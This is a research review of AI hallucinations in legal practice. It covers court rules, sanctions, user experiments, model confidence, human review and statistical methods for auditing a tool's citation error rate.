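| State Bar of California | Proposed | Authorities exist and are accurate |
| Texas | Proposed | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |

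California's proposal would amend the rule on candour to the court, so a lawyer who skipped the check could face professional discipline even if no judge imposed a fine. The state also requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of AI. Of the four proposals, only the Texas one expressly mentions holdings. Even under that proposal, a lawyer whose chatbot overstated a holding could argue that the holding was exaggerated and not fabricated.

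Not every court wants a special rule. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered requiring a certificate about AI and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit, in San Francisco, imposed a two-year certificate requirement on a single firm as part of a sanction.

Some of the more useful requirements are less formal. Langham (2026) describes a firm that filed false quotations and then began requiring a PDF of the opinion behind every quotation and every note describing a case. According to Lawyer Ex Machina, Shay Elbaum would have everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. These are the decisions a free database is most likely to lack. A lawyer can sign a certificate without opening a single case, but must at least find an opinion to attach it.

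### Whether sanctions deter

Most penalties are modest. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 158 with a dollar figure and 116 with a professional sanction. The median dollar figure, which includes opponents' legal fees as well as fines, was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support.

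Courts tend to give lighter penalties for AI mistakes to people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving such mistakes in a year. Six involved people without a lawyer, none of whom received a large fine.

The amounts are a poor measure of how bad the citations were, because courts also weigh what the lawyer did afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). It would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware imposed no penalty on a lawyer who disclosed his errors quickly. In New York's *LeTennier* case, a lawyer defended papers with 23 fake citations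 by arguing that 90% of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was not persuaded and imposed $5,000, partly because many of the fakes came after a warning.

Such repeat offences are the most direct evidence that sanctions and warnings can fail. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer promised his state's Supreme Court that he would not cite another invented case, then cited one in the next sentence. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. In Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 cases, five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. But five is a small number, and some of those filings may date from before the lawyer's first sanction.

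Evidence about the profession as a whole is weaker still. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite years of news stories, training and warnings. The count rose along with the penalties, but that doesn't show that penalties fail, because lawyers were also using AI more and the count might have risen faster without the penalties. If the apparent decline since then is real, better models could explain it as easily as fear of sanctions. In Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment, the later models invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5, although the rate did not fall steadily.

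Sanctions can increase the number of errors that come to light, even if fewer people make them. Opponents have learned to ask for payment for the time they spend exposing fake citations, according to Bloomberg Law, and one Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500. Awards of that size give lawyers a good reason to check the other side's brief.

An experiment at Boston University suggests why warnings may have a limited effect. Researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks. The warning made students significantly more likely to check the summaries, but not the mathematics. Scientific American reports that some said they already trusted ChatGPT with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. Lawyers with a filing deadline face similar time pressure. The students faced no fine,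 so the result is better evidence about warnings than about sanctions.

The Denver court's new rule makes a better study possible. Researchers could randomly sample briefs filed there before and after the start of 2027, check every citation, and compare the change in the error rate with the change in a federal appeals court that has no such rule. This would count errors that no judge noticed. Better models would affect both courts, so the comparison would also help isolate the rule's effect.

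## Experiments and surveys with lawyers and law students

An audit grades a tool's answer, but a lawyer using the tool may correct a mistake in that answer or misread an answer that was right. Experiments with users therefore grade the finished work, after whatever checking the person chose to do. They also need a comparison group without the tool, because people make mistakes too. In the Vals study, the lawyers scored lower overall than the AI products.

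### The Schwarcz trial

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial with 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan in October and early November 2024. Each student completed six tasks that the researchers developed with advice from working lawyers. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, the tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

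Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Vincent AI, a legal assistant from vLex, retrieves legal sources and ran on GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, had no legal database. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the students formed three groups that rotated through the conditions, so for every task one group worked without AI, one used Vincent AI and one used o1-preview.

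Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall quality score was the average of these five scores. The students reported how long they took. The table combines results from LawNext (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), which quotes the study's counts of invented material.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
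|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in productivity, on five of the six tasks | – | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The gains in quality came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the one clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a complaint they had been given. Because accuracy is only a fifth of the quality score, the score can rise even when accuracy falls. For example, if clarity, organisation and professionalism each rose by a point and accuracy fell by a point, the score would rise by 0.4.

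vLex announced that Vincent AI hallucinated "even less than human researchers", but that claim rests on a difference of one, 3 against 4. Even the contrast between o1-preview and no AI is uncertain. If the two conditions were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time. Each condition covered about 254 pieces of work, so even with o1-preview at most about 4% contained a hallucination.

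Schwarcz and colleagues define productivity as quality divided by time. Combining the largest quality gain with the largest time saving gives an improvement of 83% for Vincent AI (1.15 / 0.63 − 1) and 78% for o1-preview, but the reported maximums are 115% and 140%. The researchers may have calculated productivity for each student before averaging, which would let a few very fast students raise the average a lot. The journal version gives a range of 50% to 130%, but the time savings are easier to interpret.

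The design has some weaknesses:

- The same group worked without AI on the first and fourth tasks. If its students happened to be weaker than the others, both tasks would make AI look better.
- The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, after it had ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before seeing the results.
- The registration lists 153 participants, 26 more than the published results cover.
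- vLex and OpenAI provided free access to their tools, although neither funded the study.

Students may also check less carefully than a lawyer whose name goes on the filing, or more carefully than a lawyer with a deadline. Both tools are now two years old, and current models would probably invent less. The most important limitation for studying checking is that the published counts cover only finished work, so they don't show what share of the made-up items students caught. The students caught almost none of o1-preview's if there were 12 to begin with, but most of them if there were 100.

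### The trials before and after

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial, gave law students GPT-4. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The quality gains in the later trial therefore probably reflect better tools, although the two trials used different tasks.

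Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published another trial in April 2026, with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four stages:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini and the other did not.
2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions about the rule without AI or the sources.
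3. Everyone spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Everyone used Gemini to revise that work, with a limit of 20 minutes.

The students who used Gemini in the first stage did 50% to 70% better in that stage, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also did better in the third stage, when nobody could use AI. The researchers had expected early AI use to weaken students' understanding. Their results suggest that a good summary helped the students later, at least over a few hours.

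The last stage, in which participants revised drafts with AI, went less well. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a draft that scored very well partly through luck will tend to score lower the next time. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so we can't tell how much. Still, the researchers' advice not to use AI when tired or short of time is sensible, because a hurried user is unlikely to notice that a revision has weakened an argument.

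### Links, passages and explanations

Adding links to an answer makes people somewhat less likely to accept it when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) showed 308 American adults answers from a fictional AI model called Theta to hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

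| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Most chatbots give both links and explanations, and when people saw both, they accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only the answer.

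Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that had links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites other research in which people often left links unopened but engaged more with evidence built into the answer, for example under a dropdown button.

The 77% would probably be lower for lawyers working in their own field. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided, so many participants may have agreed with Theta because they already believed the wrong answer. The links were better than many that chatbots give, because they all led to real, relevant pages. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a citation to a real case that doesn't support the claim.

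Showing the relevant passage saves the user from opening a link and searching the page. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false version was that predator sightings fell by 70%. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a model.

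The people with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more of the errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify the answer it was given, so readers might miss fewer errors with a more neutral explanation. The full article may still be better for complex answers. In law, a search for matching paragraphs could miss an exception to a rule, because the exception may use none of the words in the AI's answer.

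*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting, which keeps the original text in view, cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

Warnings have a less certain effect. The one in the Boston University experiment worked for summaries but not for mathematics.

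### Whether a model's confidence helps

Checking would take much less time if a model's stated confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested whether it does, using 60 questions on Indian contract law. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted the wrong answers with a score of at least 9.

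| | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a score of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

A user who checked only answers scored below 9 would have found 3 of ChatGPT's 7 errors, 5 of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19. One of Perplexity's errors was a made-up seven-day period for correcting a breach of contract, where the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

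The paper's main measure, the "high-confidence error rate", divides the last column by all 60 questions, which gives 6.7%, 15.0% and 31.7%. A model can therefore get a low rate by making few errors, even if it is overconfident about all of them. The paper doesn't report the share of answers with a score of 9 that were wrong, which a user would need in order to know how far to trust that score.

The instructions probably raised the models' own scores, because they told each model to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and give a "definitive verdict". The researchers acknowledge this, yet they criticise Meta AI for treating an unsettled point of law as settled. A model allowed to say the law is unclear might give more useful scores, but these results are a good reason not to use a chatbot's own score to decide which answers to check.

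### What people say about checking

The same paper includes a survey of 380 Indian law students. Of these, 79% said they had come across a fake case citation from an AI tool, and 82% knew that submitting one to a court could be punished as contempt. But 71% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 53% said they checked AI output only "sometimes".

Students who said they had encountered fake citations several times rated how often they check citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who said they never had. The researchers suggest that students learn to check by encountering fake citations, but note that their data cannot prove this. It is at least as plausible that checking leads students to discover fakes, because a student who never looks up a citation is unlikely to find out that it is fake. If so, some of the 21% who reported no fake citations had seen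 some without noticing.

All of these answers are students' self-reports. Kim and colleagues instead recorded clicks and found that 61% of their participants never opened a source. Those participants were paid $3.75 to answer trivia questions, so they can't be compared directly with the law students. A better test would record which cases law students open during an assignment and then ask them how much they checked.

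*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a study by Princeton researchers, reports interviews with 16 current or former American public defenders and one investigator, held between March 2025 and March 2026. Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and they often handle hundreds of cases each. Ten of the 17 interviewees had not used AI professionally, so the interviews are partly evidence about why people avoid the tools.

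Some interviewees found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to catch than obvious citation errors. One research attorney asked a tool about ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial. The decision was about a later trial and did not address the question, and a citation lookup would not have revealed the mismatch.

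All participants said a person must verify AI output. Several described doing so, for example by searching an AI transcript for a keyword and listening to the original recording at that point. One doubted that others would be as careful under time pressure and wanted regulation to require the check.

### Whether human review makes a tool safe

Vendors and courts often treat human review as the safeguard against AI errors. Worledge and colleagues provide unusually good data for testing that safeguard, because they measured the AI alone, people alone and people using the AI on the same task. The task was to review requests for default judgment (a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond) in debt collection cases in Los Angeles.

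Their assistant checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. For each one, it finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. A program then confirms that this evidence appears in the filings before a model writes a recommendation. The reviewer sees the recommendation with its evidence and can open the original page with the quotation highlighted.

The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave half the experiment's reviews to students with the assistant. With it, students were 26% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. Averaging the published accuracy figures over the seven requirements gives these error rates:

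| | Share of requirements judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 11.6% |
| Assistant alone | 7.3% |
| Students with the assistant | 6.3% |

The assistant clearly helped the students, but they made only a small net reduction in its errors, about 14%, which was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues also report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The net reduction could still be small if the students also rejected some correct recommendations.

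Suppose the tool is wrong on a share *e* of items, the reviewer misses a share *m* of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *o* of the tool's correct answers. Then

error rate after review = *em* + (1 − *e*)*o*

Here *e* is 7.3% and the error rate after review is 6.3%. If the students missed half of the assistant's errors, the missed errors account for 3.65 points. The other 2.65 points must come from correct recommendations that the students overturned, which makes *o* about 2.86%. If they missed fewer than half, *o* must be higher.

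With those values, review reduces errors only when the tool's own error rate is above about 5.4%. If a better tool had an error rate of 3%, the same reviewers would raise it to 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.0286, or about 4.3%. People might learn to trust a better tool and overturn fewer of its answers, but they would probably also miss more of its remaining errors. The calculation applies to tasks that call for judgment. Someone who looks up a citation and finds a different case at that page is very unlikely to be wrong to reject it.

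The paper analyses 408 reviews, although 66 students with 12 cases each should have produced 792. Few of the cases had serious defects, so the study provides little evidence of how often people miss the worst errors. It also can't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of the recommendations, because the published comparison has no group that saw recommendations without quotations.

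Review also takes time. Schwarcz, who is optimistic about legal AI, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly. The students in Los Angeles had ten minutes per case, while the court's research attorneys spend about four. Those attorneys work without the assistant, and their hurried reviews can miss serious defects. In a sample of 92 requests, 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements studied.

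Reviewers may be especially poor at noticing errors that support what they already think. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, describes a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached a decision and then asked a language model to write the reasons for it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, and the study's researchers concluded that judges could easily overlook errors in them. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument is in much the same position, with no opponent to look for errors unless the case is contested.

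## Measuring the error rate of one tool in one workplace

A published error rate describes particular tools doing particular tasks, often more than a year before anyone reads about it. A firm, court or hospital needs to know how often its own tool makes errors on its own work, and that rate can be very different from the published one even when the questions are the same. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems that people had posted on Reddit, removed any hint of location, and asked three models from late 2024 which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to name the exact provision and summarise it. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the real text.

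| | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Minor errors included citing subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1) for California's 21-day deadline for returning a deposit. The totals include 86 of the 900 answers in which the model named no law. Without those, the rates for any error rise to 50%, 61% and 68%.

Error rates varied by area of law as well as by city. In Sydney, the models got 41% of employment questions and 79% of housing questions wrong. All 32 answers that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act were wrong, compared with 39% of those that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia. The percentages are out of date, but a tenants' advice service and an employment firm in the same city would still be unwise to rely on the same error rate.

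An invented case also does less damage in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance for New York's courts and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, for example, lets a lawyer check less when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Bar guidance tells offices to run their own pilots, which Williams criticises as unrecorded, unshared and based on whatever documents were at hand. Testing a random sample of documents and writing down the method would fix much of this.

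### A sampling audit, step by step

1. **Define the unit and the error.** The unit can be a claim, a citation or a whole document. The audit also needs a written rule for what counts as wrong, for instance whether a pinpoint that is one page off is an error.

2. **Draw a random sample by type of work.** Picking the drafts that look suspicious gives a misleading rate. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), under one test condition, an automatic scorer's flags were right 67% of the time on a set of hard cases and 96% of the time in a representative sample (23 of 24).

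3. **Have two people grade each item blind.** They should not see each other's grades or know whether a person or the tool wrote the text. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, did this at a Dutch hospital with 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by GPT-4o. Both graders trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. Including human work shows how much of the error rate is due to the tool.

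4. **Settle disagreements.** A third person decides, and the audit reports how often the first two disagreed. Errors in the answer key can otherwise look like errors by the tool, as they did in the fifty-state survey test.

5. **Report the rate with its interval**, for each type of work and overall.

6. **Repeat the audit after each update** to the tool, and when the work or the law changes.

The following figures are for an invented firm whose tool produced 10,000 citations in three months. The firm sampled 456 of them in proportion to the amount of each kind of work.

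| | Citations | Sampled | Wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research memos | 7,000 | 319 | 6 | 1.9% | 0.7–4.0% |
| Briefs | 2,500 | 114 | 7 | 6.1% | 2.5–12.2% |
| Surveys of state law | 500 | 23 | 5 | 21.7% | 7.5–43.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 456 | 18 | 3.9% | 2.4–6.2% |

The overall rate is fairly precise, but the one for surveys is not. The firm could sample more surveys, as long as it then weights each rate by that type's share of the work:

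overall rate = 0.70 × 1.9% + 0.25 × 6.1% + 0.05 × 21.7% = 3.9%

Averaging the three rates without weights would give 9.9%. Sampling equal numbers from groups of very different sizes also makes the overall estimate less precise, even with the right weights. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's exam answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points with equal samples from each group and 2.5 with samples proportional to group size.

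Real audits rarely go this smoothly. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the doctors graded 356 of the 7,545 drafts. The doctors had volunteered for the trial, knew that AI had written the drafts, and mostly graded fewer than they were asked to. They also graded notes from their own consultations, which made their grades less independent but helped them notice what was missing. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the graded notes.

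### How many items to check

An audit can find no errors even when the tool makes some. If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that 150 randomly chosen citations are all correct is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2%, so the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2% after an audit of 150 citations finds no errors. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. If *n* items contain no errors, the upper limit of the error rate is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

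To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an audit needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

items. For a rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many.

Small audits leave a lot of doubt about a tool's true error rate. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 AI drafts and found one with invented content, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%.

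If two people each spend five minutes grading every citation, an audit of 456 citations takes 76 hours of work. A large firm can spare that time more easily than a legal aid office can. Offices that use the same tool for similar work could share the grading if they agree on definitions.

Using a model judge may not save much human grading, because people must still grade a sample to estimate how often the judge accepts correct items (*s*) and wrong ones (*a*). If the judge accepts a share *q* of all items, the share that is correct is (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). For example, if a judge accepts 94% of all citations, 98% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones, then 94.1% of the citations are correct. But *s* and *a* are estimates, and errors in them carry over to the result. When Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges of one another on a multiple-choice exam, only 6 of the 56 pairings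 needed fewer human grades than a simple random sample of the same precision. On a second exam, with images, none did. Results could differ for legal citations, although judging whether a page supports a claim is harder than marking a multiple-choice answer.

Checking in batches and stopping as soon as the error rate looks acceptable also makes the ordinary confidence interval invalid, because the audit is more likely to end when the observed rate is low by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method for continuous audits on a limited budget. The method selects each new item for human review with a probability that can depend on earlier results, and produces intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

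Comparing two versions of a tool takes more data than measuring one. With 456 citations from each version and error rates near 5%, the difference has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 7% could be due to chance. Running the same saved requests through both versions usually makes the comparison more precise. However, the error rate on saved requests may differ from the rate on future work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, which is less certain. A firm should therefore add a fresh random sample of requests each time it compares versions.

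### From citations to documents

If each of a document's *m* citations has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

| Error rate per citation | 10 citations | 40 citations | 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

A tool's error rate would have to be below 0.13% per citation to keep the risk of any error in a 40-citation brief below 5%. By the rule of three, showing that a tool meets this standard would require checking about 2,300 of its citations and finding no errors. Few offices could do that, so sampling can't replace checking every citation in a brief before filing it.

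The table assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster in particular documents, for example because a search failed or the subject was obscure. Suppose that one brief in ten has an error rate of 20% and the rest have no errors. The average is still 2% per citation, but only about 10% of 40-citation briefs contain an error, instead of 55%. With the same average, the share of briefs containing an error can range from 2%, if each brief's citations are either all right or all wrong, to 80%, if no brief has more than one error. An office that wants to know how many of its briefs contain an error should therefore sample whole briefs instead of estimating the number from the rate per citation.

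Clustering also makes a sample less informative, because twelve citations from one brief tell an auditor less than one citation from each of twelve briefs. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of citations sampled per document and *ρ* measures how strongly errors in the same document go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the 456 citations come from 38 briefs, 12 from each, and *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 2.1. The sample is then worth about 217 independent citations, and its margin at a 5% error rate grows from 2 points to 2.9.

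### Document review as a model

Lawyers already rely on sampling when they use software to sort documents in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search huge numbers of emails and files for the relevant ones. Williams notes that American courts have accepted this practice, called technology-assisted review, for over a decade on the basis of measured samples.

In an invented example, the software selects 20,000 of 100,000 documents, and a sample shows that 60% of those, or 12,000, are relevant. Lawyers then read a random 1,000 of the 80,000 rejected documents and find 10 relevant ones, which implies about 800 among all 80,000. Estimated recall is 12,000 / 12,800, or 94%. Allowing for chance in the second sample, recall is between about 89% and 97%.

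Williams argues that this works because of three conditions that AI drafting does not meet:

- The documents form a fixed set. A generated brief is a single piece of writing, and a verdict on it does not carry over to the next one.
- People can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost. Checking a generated argument properly can take as much work as writing it.
- The legal standard is itself a rate. Missing 5% of relevant documents may be acceptable, but a single invented case in a brief may not be.

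The last objection is right, but Williams goes too far in concluding that "statistical methods do not apply". The citations that a tool produced last quarter are a fixed set, and a person can look up a sample of them for a reasonable price. The error rate in that sample is a fair estimate for next quarter if the tool and the work stay much the same. Williams also calls for measured failure rates for each legal task, which would require this kind of sampling.

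The comparison fails most clearly for omissions. In document review, a missed document is still in the rejected pile, and reviewers can find it by sampling that pile. When a tool leaves out a controlling case, the office has no similar set of rejected items to sample. It could have a second lawyer research a few questions from scratch and compare the results, but this is expensive and the second lawyer may miss the same case.

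### Weighting errors by harm

A plain error rate gives a wrong page number the same weight as an invented case. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors to rate each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. An irrelevant mention that a patient could use a computer was rated 1, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes was rated 4. Hallucinations appeared in 11.5% of the notes, but only 5.3% of notes had an error of any kind rated 4 or 5.

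They also gave each note a quality score out of 4, adding up 1 − 0.2 × severity for each of four types of error (wrong inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias). This formula gives too little weight to serious errors. A note with a single error of severity 4 scores 3.2, the same as a note with one trivial error of each type. The median score was a perfect 4.0, but a median doesn't show how many notes were dangerous. The median also hid a difference in the Dutch study, where the doctors' and the model's summaries had the same median total score but the graders trusted fewer of the model's. Publishing the share of documents at each level of severity is safer than publishing a single average.

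Serious errors are rare, so comparing their rates takes large samples. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records written by DeepSeek, ChatGPT and doctors, with 256 from each, and found high-harm errors in 8 of DeepSeek's, 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the doctors'. The study reports that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.02), but an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.16.

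The harm an error does also depends on whether someone catches it. In the emergency department study, six doctors edited the draft with the imaginary splint, and all but the least experienced removed the splint. An office can estimate how often its reviewers miss errors by planting some in drafts and counting how many remain after review, then removing those before the drafts leave the office. Expected harm is the error rate times the harm per error times the share of errors that reviewers miss. The figures in this example are invented, and a wrong page counts as 1 unit of harm.

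| | Errors per 1,000 citations | Harm per error | Missed in review | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | 30 | 1 | 60% | 18 |
| Invented case | 5 | 50 | 2% | 5 |
| Overstated holding | 10 | 20 | 40% | 80 |

An invented case does more harm than any other single error, but reviewers nearly always catch it with a database lookup, so this office should spend most of its checking time on holdings. It should also test whether other reasonable weights would change that decision. Here an invented case would need a weight of 800 instead of 50 to matter as much as overstated holdings.

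### What guidance and purchasing rules ask for

Official rules mostly call for vendor documents rather than a local error rate. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, makes "truth-seeking" a contract requirement when US federal agencies buy language models. Agencies must request a use policy, a summary card for the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also request benchmark scores and features that make the model cite its sources. An agency could do all of this without checking any of the model's answers on its own work. The Department of Energy (2026) has told its contracting staff to put the memo's requirements into solicitations.

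NIST's guidance is closer to a local audit, but it is voluntary. A draft on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing tests around their own goals.

Ontario gave accuracy little weight when it approved 20 AI scribes for doctors, after testing each on two simulated consultations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine of the scribes invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. According to JMIR, doctors objected that the tests dated from 2024 and ignored the doctor's own review of each note. Two consultations are also far too few to clear a product. By the same reasoning as the rule of three,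 a scribe that invented nothing in either test could still invent information in up to 78% of consultations.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) recommended giving accuracy, bias and security more weight in future purchases, setting minimum scores for them, and requiring live demonstrations. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, refused to change the weights but said it would consider demonstrations. It agreed to set minimum scores but said these would emphasise security and privacy, without mentioning accuracy.
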